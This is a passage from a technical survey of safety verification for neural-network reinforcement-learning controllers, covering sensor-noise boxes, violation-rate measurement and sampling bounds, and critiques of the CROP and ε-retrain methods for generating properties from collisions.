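Real errors do not always follow a bell curve. *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (2022) reports small noise and spurious detections in the laser data of a TurtleBot3. A spurious detection can have any value, so a narrow interval will not contain the true distance. One could instead use 11 boxes, each giving a different beam its full interval and the others their usual width. Together they would cover any single false reading.

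The robot in that study also made ten decisions per second but received only five scans per second, so it sometimes acted on an old one. If a robot approaches a wall at 0.2 metres per second, a scan that is 0.1 seconds old overstates the distance by 2 cm. Because the direction of this error is known, the interval needs to be wider only on the near side.

Robust reinforcement learning uses such boxes while the robot is running. In the method described in Everett's tutorial, the network predicts the total future reward of each action. At every step, a program draws a box around the current reading, computes a lower bound on each prediction over the whole box, and selects the action with the highest lower bound. This always yields an action, whereas a verifier may only report that the decision is sensitive to noise. The guarantee holds only if the box is at least as wide as the actual disturbance.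 Everett assumes that the designer knows this size or can set it from σ. One problem he leaves open is how to adjust the width during operation, without losing the guarantee, when the size of the disturbance is unknown.

A width that suits one state may be too large for another. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network. At one of them, the advisory stayed the same throughout a box of width 0.05 but changed within a box of width 0.1. At others, it did not change even within a box of width 0.2. They conclude that acceptable thresholds need to be set individually. The width also affects how long a proof takes. At one point, a proof took 6 seconds for a width of 0.02 and about four hours for 0.2.

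### Noise in a parking controller

Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, studied much larger disturbances. Their controller parks a simulated car using the last five scans from 61 laser beams, which makes 305 distance inputs. They took three critical moments from successful parking runs, such as one with another car close behind, and defined two sets of dangerous outputs for each. One set consists of nearly full throttle with a sharp left turn and no braking. Marabou, a widely used verifier, found that the controller produced no output from any of the six sets when the inputs had no noise.

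They then added normally distributed noise to the laser readings, which run from −1 to 1, and increased its standard deviation step by step to above 1. In separate tests, they replaced a growing share of the readings with arbitrary values, as rain or a broken sensor might. They ran 1,000 trials for each test.

For most of the dangerous outputs, violations increased under moderate noise and decreased under heavy noise. With bell-curve noise, the controller produced the dangerous sharp left turn in up to 11% of trials. This rate rose until the standard deviation reached about 0.6, then fell as the car increasingly stood still instead. Standing still is usually safe when parking and would allow the system to hand control to the driver.

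Bellotti and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for collisions taught the controller to move only when it was safe. That may be right, but very noisy inputs also fall outside the network's training range. This network could be standing still there by chance, and another might accelerate.

The study is better evidence about typical behaviour under noise than about worst cases, because each trial apparently checked one noisy input. Unlike a proof over a box of inputs, a thousand harmless trials do not rule out a dangerous reading between the ones tested. The researchers leave the verification of input ranges to future work.

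The dangerous outputs were also set by hand, from trial runs in the simulator, and they too leave a gap. With a car close behind, one set covers reversing at a throttle between 0.05 and 0.5, and the other covers reversing at 0.75 or more. Neither set includes reversing at 0.6, although it is hardly safer than reversing at 0.5.

### What the designer has to know

Every term in the distance formula depends on the robot's size, top speed, brakes or sensor. Moving obstacles add more unknowns. An obstacle approaching at speed u covers a further u(t + v/a) before the robot stops, and it may still hit the robot afterwards. Obstacles can also come from behind, so Marzari and colleagues wrote additional properties for the robot's back.

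Writing down every dangerous situation is impractical, so published studies use few properties. Marzari and colleagues say earlier work used three to five, mostly general rules such as not turning right when close to an obstacle on the right. Such rules miss many unsafe situations. When Marchesini and colleagues trained a robot using only hand-written properties, on average fewer than one property applied to each unsafe state it encountered.

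For some machines, this method hardly works. A wheeled robot's distance from a wall translates directly into an interval for one input. But whether a four-legged robot falls depends on many joint angles and speeds together, and the dangerous combinations are difficult to describe with one interval per input. Marchesini and colleagues found it too hard to write properties for a simulated drone, so they relied on automatically generated ones. Camera images pose a similar problem, because a designer can't describe "obstacle close ahead" with intervals for individual pixels. If a model of the machine's motion exists, a designer can sometimes derive the region from a control-theory proof instead.

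### What hand-set properties are good for

A hand-set property is short enough for an engineer who knows nothing about neural networks to read and criticise. A reader can see the one-sided heading interval in ACAS Xu and the missing flat walls in the TurtleBot3 boxes from the published numbers alone. Reviewing hundreds of automatically generated boxes this way would be far more work.

The designer can also fix the properties before training and apply them unchanged to any number of controllers. Amir and colleagues trained controllers with three different algorithms and kept 780 that had each reached the goal in at least 96% of training runs. Of these, 752 still violated at least one of the three collision properties. Each check usually took only seconds. A faster search, which follows the network's gradient towards a violation, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that the verifier found.

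The result for the other 28 does not rule out driving forward inside the box, because Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if "forward" outscored the other actions by a set margin. They used this margin to compare the algorithms fairly, but it was larger than the gap between the best and second-best scores in three quarters of ordinary decisions.

Some controllers also pass because they are overly conservative. To detect this, Amir and colleagues looked for the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which each controller would still drive forward. Only two of the 780 controllers passed all the safety and progress checks. One would drive forward with an obstacle slightly over 0.42 metres away, while the other never would with an obstacle closer than 0.88 metres.

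Perhaps the most important advantage is that a designer can forbid something that has never happened. A method that learns from collisions first needs at least a simulated collision, and rare situations may never come up during training. A designer can write a property about two aircraft meeting head-on at full speed before anyone has simulated it.

However, a verdict on such a property doesn't show how serious a failure is. Among the 752 controllers that failed, one that drives forward in a tiny corner of the box counts the same as one that does so almost everywhere.

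## Measuring how much of a neighbourhood is unsafe

The violation rate is the share of a neighbourhood's volume on which the controller breaks the postcondition:

violation rate = volume of the unsafe part of X / volume of X.

Suppose the front interval runs from 0 to 0.08, and the controller wrongly drives forward at every reading from 0.06 up. The violation rate is then 0.02/0.08, or 25%. The safe rate is the remaining 75%.

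A yes-or-no verdict is too coarse to guide training. If training reduces the unsafe share of a neighbourhood from 80% to 1%, the verdict is "violated" at every check along the way, so it doesn't show that the controller is improving. This is normal for broad rules such as "never turn left when an obstacle is close on the left", which cover so many situations that controllers rarely satisfy them in every one.

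A controller's reward cannot replace a measurement of how much of a neighbourhood is unsafe. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) tracked the safe rate of a TurtleBot3 controller while it learned to navigate. Late in training, the robot seemed to have mastered the task, but its safe rate dropped because it had begun to take shorter paths closer to obstacles. The safe rate was high at the start of training, when the robot hardly moved, so a low violation rate alone does not make a controller useful.

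### Counting exactly

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compute the rate with ProVe, a tool that cuts the box into pieces and bounds the network's outputs on each piece. If the forbidden action's highest possible score is below some other action's lowest possible score, the controller never selects the forbidden action there, and the piece is safe. If the forbidden action's lowest possible score is above every other action's highest, the piece is unsafe. ProVe cuts the undecided pieces again and finally adds up the volumes of the unsafe ones.

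In the example above, halving the interval twice gives two safe pieces, 0 to 0.04 and 0.04 to 0.06, and an unsafe one from 0.06 to 0.08. No piece mixes safe and unsafe readings because the controller's behaviour changes exactly at a cut, 0.06. If it changed at 0.056, one piece would always contain both, however many times ProVe halved the interval. ProVe therefore stops at a minimum size, which Corsi and colleagues set to the precision of the robot's laser, so its "exact" result is exact only at that resolution.

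The list of unsafe pieces can also serve as a safeguard while the machine is running. Corsi and colleagues describe a robot arm that takes about 0.01 seconds for each small movement. At the low violation rates they measured, a program could search the whole list in less time than that, so it could check every state before the arm moved. At a violation rate of about 12%, the search would take 1.02 seconds, which is too slow.

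Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, turned the calculation into a general counting problem. They place a fine grid over the box and count the unsafe points. Any complete verifier can do the counting by checking whether a box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the program halves the box and repeats both checks on each half. For a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, a grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The program found 8,951 of them unsafe, or 87.7%.

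Counting violations is at least as hard as finding a single one, and probably much harder. Marzari and colleagues prove that it is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. In their experiments, exact counting took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and with five inputs it did not finish within 24 hours. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) work on speeding up counting in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, but faster tools do not change the worst-case complexity.

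### Estimating the rate from random points

A much faster method is to draw m random points from the box, run the network on each, and estimate the unsafe fraction as the number of times it chooses the forbidden action divided by m. CROP, the method that turns collisions into new properties, uses this estimate because Marzari and colleagues consider exact verification too slow to run inside the training loop.

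Marchesini and colleagues compared sampling with ProVe on ten networks saved at random moments during training. They used the three properties for obstacles in front, on the left and on the right.

| Method | Mean violation rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| ProVe | 76.53% | 2 min 37 s |
| 100 points | 76.00% | 0.053 s |
| 1,000 points | 76.13% | 0.056 s |
| 10,000 points | 76.17% | 0.060 s |

Sampling time hardly grows with the number of points because modern hardware runs the network on many inputs at once. Even with 10,000 points, sampling was about 2,600 times faster than ProVe.

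The result for 100 points looks more accurate than a single estimate of that size would be because the table averages over 30 combinations of network and property, so errors largely cancel out. At a true rate of 76.5%, a single estimate from 100 points is typically off by about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 points, the typical error of the average should be below 0.1 percentage points if the samples were independent. The average actually differs from ProVe's figure by 0.36 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. ProVe's figure may be slightly too high because of its limited resolution.

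The rates are suspiciously high. If each box restricts only one beam, as the published box for driving forward does, the three boxes differ only in which beam reads low. A controller that ignored those beams would behave the same way in all three, and because it can take only one action at a time, its rates for the three forbidden actions could add up to at most 100%. The reported rates add up to 230%. Either these controllers steered towards obstacles, or the count included something else, such as inputs where the forbidden action did not score lowest. The comparison between the methods is still informative, because their results agree too closely for them to have counted different things.

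### What a sample can promise

Let r be the true rate and r̂ the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of independent random values between 0 and 1, states that

P(|r̂ − r| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives a margin of about 1.36/√m at 95% confidence. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many points.

If a sample of m points contains no violations, the true rate r is at most about 3/m with 95% confidence. For any larger r, the chance that all m points miss the unsafe part, (1 − r)ᵐ, would be below 5%.

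| Points | Margin at 95% confidence | Highest plausible rate if no point is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.03% |

The last column stays above zero however many points are used, whereas a proof would bring it to zero. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million points.

These figures do not depend on how many inputs the network has, but the volume of an unsafe region does. A region that spans half the range of each of 13 inputs fills only 0.5¹³ of the box, or 0.012%. A sample of 10,000 points misses it entirely about 30% of the time.

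The bounds also assume that the points had no influence on the controller. If training reused the same points, it could remove the violations at those points and leave the ones between them, so each estimate needs fresh points. The 95% confidence applies to each estimate separately, so over thousands of estimates during training, some may well miss by more than the margin. Such misses matter little for a penalty that the program keeps recalculating, but they would matter for a final claim about safety.

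### Other probabilistic guarantees

Besides exact counting, Marzari and colleagues give an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples unsafe points and cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats until an exact counter can process the remaining region in a fraction of a second. After s cuts, each unsafe point has a 1 in 2ˢ chance of remaining, so multiplying the final count by 2ˢ gives the right number on average, even if the cuts were badly placed.

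A single result could still be far too high. CountingProVe therefore repeats the procedure 350 times, lowers each result slightly (by 1.4% in the experiments) and keeps the lowest value. The chance that this value exceeds the true rate is at most 0.8%. Doing the same for safe points gives an upper limit. For one ACAS Xu network that fails the property about a distant, slow intruder, the calculation took four hours and put the rate between 2.35% and 5.22%.

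Plain random sampling seems to do as well as CountingProVe. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 random points give an interval 3.3 percentage points wide at 99% confidence, whatever the network. CountingProVe's published intervals are 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points wide and took between half an hour and five hours to compute. CountingProVe is correct however good its cuts are, but so is simple random sampling, because it makes no cuts.

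A rate does not show where the unsafe states are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of listing all the safe regions of a box. This problem is #P-hard, so the paper's method, ε-ProVe, relies on samples and a statistical tool called a tolerance limit.

The simplest tolerance limit is the smallest margin among n points drawn at random from a region. An input's margin is the forbidden action's score subtracted from the best score among the other actions, so a positive margin means a safe choice. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of the region has a margin no smaller than this limit. For R = 99.9% and n = 3,000, the confidence is 95%, so a positive limit means, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of the region is unsafe.

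When a program tests many regions, it needs higher confidence in each result. If it tests 100 regions at 95% confidence each, several of the results may be false. Raising the confidence to 99.95% per region keeps the total chance of any error below 5% and takes about 7,600 points per region instead of 3,000. The extra computation is modest, but the results are still not proofs, because "safe" here means very probably almost entirely safe.

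Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attach probabilistic guarantees to the sampled value that they use as a penalty during training. These guarantees concern the accuracy of the estimate and do not limit how unsafe the controller may be. For example, an estimate that 40% of a neighbourhood is unsafe can be accurate.

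A verifier can also use sampling internally. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses samples to estimate the ranges of values inside the network, which tightens the bounds on its outputs with little extra computation. The verifier is then only probabilistically sound, because a sample can miss extreme values. The 2020 experiments by Corsi and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between formal bounds and sampling. On one network, an output varied by about 0.0091 over the whole input box. Neurify, a formal verifier, gave a range 11 wide, which was certain to contain every output but too wide to be useful. A sample of 20 points gave a range 0.0063 wide, which was close but too narrow.

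### The same unsafe states in a larger box

Suppose a wall is close ahead and the controller drives forward only if the goal lies almost straight behind the wall, at a heading between −0.05 and 0.05. It turns away at all other headings. The rate then depends on how much of the heading range the box includes:

| Heading interval | Width of the interval | Width of the unsafe part | Violation rate |
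|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 5% |

The controller and its unsafe states are the same in both rows. The second box is ten times larger, and everything it adds is safe, so the rate falls to a tenth. Widening several inputs multiplies the effect. Doubling the width of all 13 inputs of a TurtleBot3 controller makes the box 8,192 times larger, and if the added part is safe, a rate of 50% drops to 0.006%. A sample of 10,000 points would more often than not find no violation.

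A designer can lower the violation rate by widening the box to include more states where the controller is safe, so two controllers' rates are comparable only if they refer to the same box. A statement such as "the violation rate is below 1%" means little without the intervals that define the box. If the rate is used as a penalty during training, a wide box can make a serious local fault look negligible.

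Changing the scale of an input can also change the unsafe rate, though multiplying the input by a constant doesn't, because the unsafe part and the box grow by the same factor. For example, if a controller is unsafe at distances from 0.1 to 0.2 metres in a box from 0.1 to 0.4, the rate is one third. If the network received the inverse of the distance instead, the box would run from 2.5 to 10 and the unsafe part from 5 to 10, so the rate would be two thirds for the same behaviour.

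### Why the rate is not the probability of an accident

The violation rate gives every input in the box equal weight, but a robot does not visit all states equally often. In the heading example, a robot on its way to a goal usually faces the goal, so when it meets a wall, the goal will often be straight behind the wall. If this is true of 80% of its encounters with walls, the robot makes the unsafe choice in 80% of them, although the violation rate over all headings is 5%. Conversely, a controller may violate a property on half of a box and never make the mistake in practice, because no real scene produces the combinations of readings in that half.

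Corsi and colleagues called the rate an upper bound on the probability of failure, based on a pole-balancing task in which the violations lay in states that the controller rarely encountered during 10,000 episodes. That pattern may be common, since training tends to correct mistakes in states that come up often, but the heading example shows that it is not guaranteed. They were more careful in their 2020 paper, where they wrote that the rates do not measure the true probability of a violation, because states are not equally likely to occur.

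The rate can still help in choosing between controllers. In the 2021 study, Corsi and colleagues selected six aircraft collision-avoidance networks that had all achieved the maximum reward but whose violation rates ranged from about 50% to about 5%. They estimated collisions by comparing each network's choices with the correct actions in a set of dangerous situations. The estimates fell from 14.21% to 0.72%, in the same order as the violation rates.

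Six networks, chosen for their different violation rates, are not much evidence. No fixed factor converts the violation rate into the collision estimate, because the rate halved between the networks at about 10% and 5% while the estimate fell by four fifths. The estimate also involved no simulated flights, so it counts wrong choices rather than collisions.

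## Building neighbourhoods from unsafe events and merging them

A violation rate is always measured over a box of inputs, and designers have struggled to specify these boxes for drones and other machines with complicated dynamics. A training program can generate them instead. Whenever the cost signal is positive, the program draws a box around the state where the controller made its mistake and, in most versions, forbids the action the controller took there. Luca Marzari and Enrico Marchesini co-wrote the papers on all three published methods that work this way, so the methods are successive versions of one idea.

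### A fixed box after every unsafe event

Marchesini and colleagues introduced generated boxes to fill the gaps between hand-set ones. A collision shows only that one action was wrong in one state, so the robot may have to collide many times in similar places before the controller learns the pattern. With a box around the state, the training program can also estimate how often the controller would repeat the action nearby, by sampling states that the robot does not have to visit.

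Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and collides. The program draws a box of fixed size around s and forbids a inside it. It then samples states from the box, and the penalty is the share of them in which the controller selects a. If that share is 80%, the penalty is 0.8. If training later reduces the share to 20%, the penalty for a similar collision falls to 0.2, whereas a fixed collision penalty would not change. When boxes set by hand also contain s, the program averages the penalty over all the boxes that contain s.

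This requires no knowledge of the machine's dynamics, but someone still has to choose the size of the neighbourhood. For the simulated drone, Marchesini and colleagues used 0.05 for every input. They forbid actions that match the failed one "up to decimal precision", because the drone's actions are continuous and the network would hardly ever output exactly the same numbers again. If that means the first decimal place, then after a failure at 0.43 the controller can still output 0.51, which may be just as dangerous.

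The method neither stores its boxes in a buffer nor merges them, as Marzari (2026) points out in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, a doctoral thesis that covers all three methods. Each collision produces a new box, even if the robot hit the same wall a moment earlier.

### CROP, line by line

CROP, short for Collection and Refinement of Online Properties, adds a buffer and merging. Marzari and colleagues print the algorithm as a short listing, which amounts to the following steps:

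1. At the start of each episode, empty the buffer of stored properties.
2. After each step, check the cost signal. Continue only if it is positive.
3. Take the previous state, the one in which the controller chose its last action. For each input x of that state, write the interval from x − w to x. Together these intervals form the new box.
4. Make the last action the forbidden one.
5. Go through the stored properties that forbid the same action and whose box contains the previous state.
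6. If no similar property exists, add the new one to the buffer. Otherwise, merge the two.
7. Estimate the violation rate by sampling and use it as a penalty.

The initial width w can be arbitrarily small, because merging is supposed to give the boxes their final shape. The width of a hand-set box instead comes from the robot's speed and size.

The interval in step 3 extends only downwards from the observed value. Marzari explains that this avoids configurations that may be impossible. In open space, most laser beams return the maximum reading of 1, so an interval from 1 to 1 + w would contain no possible reading except 1 itself. The interval can still include impossible values at the lower end of the scale. A front reading of 0.03 with a width of 0.05 gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.03, so the program has to cut off the negative part.

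Another argument for extending the interval downwards is that if driving forward caused a collision at a front reading of 0.03, it would also do so at 0.02, while at 0.06 it might be harmless. But this depends on the input. If the unsafe event is that a robot exceeds a speed limit, lower speeds are safer, so the box extends in the wrong direction. For an input that gives the direction of the goal, neither side is more dangerous.

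Emptying the buffer keeps it from growing without limit and restricts the penalty to situations from the current episode. Merging can therefore happen only if an episode contains several unsafe events. In the environments that Marzari and colleagues used, a collision triggers the cost signal but does not end the episode. If it did, the buffer would never hold more than one box.

### Deciding which boxes are similar

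Two collisions can involve the same action and still have little in common. The robot may drive forward into something straight ahead, or forward into something that only its leftmost beams detect. CROP keeps such cases apart with two parameters: a danger interval D, which contains the readings that count as potentially unsafe, and a threshold β. Two boxes X and X′ are dissimilar if, for at least one input i,

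(Xᵢ ⊆ D or X′ᵢ ⊆ D) and gap(Xᵢ, X′ᵢ) > β,

where the gap is the distance between the nearest ends of the two intervals, or zero if they touch or overlap. In all other cases the boxes are similar.

In the published illustration, D runs from 0 to 0.09 and β is 0.1. The first beam's interval is 0.95 to 1 in one box and 0.04 to 0.09 in the other. The second interval lies inside D, and the gap between the two is 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86, which is larger than β, so the program keeps the boxes separate. A larger β would lead to more merging and fewer boxes. Marzari and colleagues also chose 0.1 for their experiments, as a compromise between the number of properties and the information they give the controller.

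To merge two similar boxes, the program takes the lower of the two lower ends and the higher of the two upper ends in every input. Another illustration shows a merged box with these intervals:

| Beam | Merged interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 to 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 (front) | 0 to 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.7 | 0.45 |

The box is narrow for the two beams that hit the obstacle and wide for the others, much as a designer would have shaped it. CROP's rule produces this shape because it ignores differences between readings that both lie outside the danger interval.

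However, the designer has to supply D. Which readings are dangerous depends on the robot's size and speed, and CROP was meant to make this kind of task knowledge unnecessary. The designer still writes less than a full set of properties would require, because one interval covers all beams and all actions.

The rule has a side effect once a merged interval has outgrown D. Consider three collisions, all from driving forward, that differ in only two beams:

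| Collision | Front beam | Beam to its left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| B | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| C | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.04 to 0.09 |

A and C are dissimilar, because A's front interval lies inside D and the gap between it and C's is 0.41. But if B arrives before C, A and B merge, since their gap is only 0.05. The merged box's front interval runs from 0.04 to 0.19 and no longer lies inside D. When C arrives, neither front interval lies inside D, so the rule ignores the difference between them. C then joins the merged box, whose front interval grows to run from 0.04 to 0.55. If C had arrived before B, A and C would have started as separate boxes.

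In this example the wide box is probably right, because the obstacle on the left is close in all three collisions and may be enough to rule out driving forward. Still, the properties that the robot trains on depend on the order in which the collisions happened to occur.

### What the printed loop would do

Taken literally, CROP's listing would never store a property. Step 5 loops only over stored boxes that contain the previous state, and step 6, which adds new boxes, is inside that loop. The buffer is empty at the start of each episode, so step 6 never runs and the buffer stays empty until the episode ends.

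Starting with a box already in the buffer would help little. If the stored box contains the previous state, then for every input, its interval and the new box's interval both contain the value x, so all the gaps are zero and the two boxes always count as similar. The program merges them and never reaches the instruction to add a box.

Such a merge can extend the stored box only downwards. Let the stored interval run from l to u, with x somewhere inside it. The merged interval is

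[min(l, x − w), max(u, x)] = [min(l, x − w), u].

The upper end stays fixed, and the lower end moves down by at most w, which happens when x equals l. A box that starts with width w is therefore at most 2w wide after one merge. If the boxes in the illustration started with a width of 0.05, as those in the other published examples do, a single merge could not have made the fifth beam's interval 0.45 wide.

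A new collision would also rarely fall inside an existing box, because each state lies at the top corner of the box built from it, so none of the new readings could be higher. Suppose the next collision produces slightly different readings, each independently as likely to be higher as lower. All 23 inputs of the robot in the CROP experiments would then be lower in only one of 2²³ (about 8.4 million) cases. The true chance is higher, because real readings are not independent and beams that return the maximum both times do not differ, but the condition is still very restrictive.

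The software almost certainly differs from the listing, since Marzari and colleagues report that CROP collected many properties during training. A plausible correction is to compare the new box with every stored box that forbids the same action, merge it with a similar one if one exists, and add it otherwise. This matches the description in the text and would allow the merge in the illustration. The thesis reprints the listing with the same condition, so anyone who implements CROP from either version will have to correct that condition.

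### Retrain areas

Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, use the boxes to choose where some training episodes start. Episodes normally begin in random states, so a robot that has just made a mistake may not return to a similar situation for a long time. ε-retrain stores a box around the state before each unsafe event and starts some later episodes inside these boxes, called retrain areas. The probability of doing so is ε, which is unrelated to the width w. In the published settings, ε starts at 1, falls steadily over the first three quarters of training, and then stays at 0.5.

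The program builds a box of width w, searches its buffer for a similar one, merges the two if it finds one, and stores the result. Unlike CROP's listing, this works with an empty buffer, because the program stores the box whether or not it finds a similar one. However, the printed version does not delete the old box after a merge. Unless the merging routine deletes it, the number of boxes still grows with every event, and the merged box overlaps the old one. The published settings limit the buffer to 500 areas.

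The test for similarity is stricter than CROP's. The distance between two intervals is the larger of the differences between their ends:

d([l, u], [l′, u′]) = max(|l − l′|, |u − u′|).

Two boxes are similar only if this distance is at most β in every input, and there is no danger interval. The merge formula is the same as CROP's:

[min(l, l′), max(u, u′)].

The following merge uses three inputs, a width of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.03:

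| Input | Stored box | New box | Distance | Merged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front beam | 0 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.06 |
| Next beam | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Side beam | 0.95 to 1 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.92 to 1 |

No distance exceeds 0.03, so the boxes merge. Suppose a third event has a side interval of 0.91 to 0.96. The lower ends of this interval and the merged one differ by only 0.01, but their upper ends differ by 0.04, so the third event starts a separate box.

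The side interval in the merged box is now 0.08 wide, which is exactly w + β, and it can never get any wider. To see why, let the stored interval run from l to u and the new one from a to a + w. If both ends of the merged interval come from the new box, its width is w. If the lower end comes from the new box and the upper end from the stored one, the width is

u − a = w + (u − (a + w)) ≤ w + β,

because similar intervals have upper ends at most β apart. If the lower end comes from the stored box and the upper end from the new one, the width is w + (a − l), which is again at most w + β. And if both ends come from the stored box, the width does not change. Every box starts with width w, so no sequence of such merges can push an interval beyond w + β. The argument relies on one of the two boxes always being new, as it is in the printed algorithm. Merging two boxes that had both already grown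 could exceed the limit.

The published experiments used a β of 0.03 and a different w for each type of task:

| Task | Inputs | w | Greatest width after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated running robots | 12 and 18 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Power grid | 18 | 0 | 0.03 |

For navigation, w is the precision of the simulated laser. In every task, β is larger than w, so two boxes can count as similar without touching.

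Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, treat generated properties and retrain areas as the same thing with two uses, penalising the controller and restarting it. The boxes do come from the same kind of event, but the methods then handle them quite differently:

| | Fixed-size box | CROP | ε-retrain |
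|---|---|---|---|
| Initial box | around the state | from x − w to x | around the state |
| Forbidden action | the last one | the last one | none |
| Merging | none | if dangerous readings are close | if all inputs are close |
| Lifetime | one event | one episode | many episodes |
| Use | penalty | penalty | starting states |

CROP would merge the two boxes underlying its five-beam illustration, while ε-retrain would keep them separate. If both boxes were 0.05 wide, their intervals for the fifth beam would be 0.25–0.30 and 0.65–0.70, with corresponding endpoints 0.40 apart.

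A retrain area forbids no action, so it can combine a collision from turning left with one from turning right. It is only a set of starting states, so a verifier cannot check it until someone adds a postcondition. After training, Marzari and colleagues added postconditions for three areas from the navigation task, requiring the robot's speeds to stay below the lowest ones that would cause a collision. CROP's boxes come with a postcondition, but the program discards the boxes after each episode.

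Restarting also makes impossible inputs a practical problem. The program can calculate a penalty by feeding the network any readings, even ones no room could produce. But to start an episode, the simulator has to place a robot and obstacles so that the sensors return roughly the chosen readings. The method therefore needs a simulator that can start from given states, which Marzari and colleagues list as a limitation.

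### The 2025 version

*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the journal paper in which Marzari and colleagues brought this work together, combines CROP's boxes with the sampled penalty from the fixed-size method. Its main additions concern the penalty, including the probabilistic guarantee on the sampled rate mentioned earlier.

The later version of this work, described in the thesis, also addresses a side effect of the buffer. In a Markov decision process, the reward can depend on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier. CROP's penalty breaks this condition because it uses stored boxes that depend on earlier collisions in the episode. A robot that hits the same wall in the same way in two episodes can therefore receive different penalties. The later version adds information to the state to correct for this.

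The method for generating boxes hardly changed. The danger interval, which the 2023 paper mentions only when explaining the similarity rule, is now a listed parameter. The example property no longer requires the forbidden action to score lowest. In the example, the interval for the distance to the goal now starts at 0 instead of −1.

The thesis also explains why the method is hard to extend to cameras. A box around an image contains versions of the same picture with noise added to the pixels. In the states next to a collision, the camera would take pictures from slightly different positions, and producing those requires a model of what the camera would see.

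### What merging adds

The smallest box around two boxes can contain states that belong to neither. With a single input, two intervals that touch end to end merge without adding any states. With two inputs, two equal squares that touch only at a corner merge into a square with four times the area of each, and half of that area was in neither original square.

In general, suppose two boxes of width w are offset by exactly w in k of their inputs and identical in the rest. The merged box is 2ᵏ times as large as each of them and 2ᵏ⁻¹ times as large as both together:

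| Inputs in which the boxes differ | Merged volume / joint volume |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 512 |
| 23 | 4,194,304 |

The last row corresponds to the robot in the CROP experiments. CROP would treat these two boxes as similar, because touching intervals have a gap of zero. Even if one box is offset from the other by just a tenth of its width in all 23 inputs, the merged box is still 4.7 times as large as the two together.

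Two collisions with the same wall often differ in only a few inputs, so the last row is an extreme case. But CROP can merge boxes that lie far apart in some inputs. If the two boxes in the five-beam illustration were 0.05 wide, the merged box would have about 91 times their combined volume.

This can happen even when the width is limited, as it is in ε-retrain. In the navigation task, an interval can grow from 0.025 to 0.055, or 2.2 times its original width. If that happens in all 22 inputs, the volume grows by a factor of 2.2²², which is about 34 million.

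As a result, the penalty may depend little on the collisions that produced the box. When the two original boxes make up one part in 4.2 million of the merged one, a sample of 10,000 points misses both of them 99.8% of the time. The estimate then describes only the controller's choices in states that nobody has observed. Merging can also dilute the violation rate, as any widening of a box can. If the controller errs only on the two original boxes, the rate falls from 100% to 0.00002%. Such a sharp drop is unlikely because controllers often make the same choice across nearby states, but some dilution is to be expected.

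The opposite error is to penalise good decisions. Suppose the robot collided twice while driving forward, once with the front beam at 0.04–0.09 and the next beam at 0.14–0.19, and once with these intervals swapped. Under CROP's rule, the boxes are similar enough to merge, and both intervals become 0.04–0.19. In 44% of the merged box, both beams read more than 0.09, outside the danger interval. If the other beams are clear, driving forward may be reasonable there, but it still adds to the penalty.

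This can also make merging useful. If driving forward is unsafe throughout the new region, the controller learns from two collisions what might otherwise have taken many more. Whether it is unsafe there depends on the task, and neither similarity rule checks this.

### When the last action was not to blame

Generated properties assume that the last action caused the harm. This usually holds for a TurtleBot3 among fixed obstacles, because the robot can stop or turn on the spot until the last moment. It fails for a vehicle with a long braking distance, which may already be braking as hard as it can when it hits the wall. The program then builds a box close to the wall and forbids braking there, although the mistake was not braking several steps earlier. Repeated collisions of this kind would teach the controller not to brake.

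The navigation environments can produce a similar error in another way. Their obstacles are visible to the laser but not solid, so the robot can drive through them. If the cost signal stays positive while the robot is inside an obstacle, every step produces another event, and every event after the first starts from a state where the collision has already happened. The program forbids driving on from these states, even though that may be the quickest way out.

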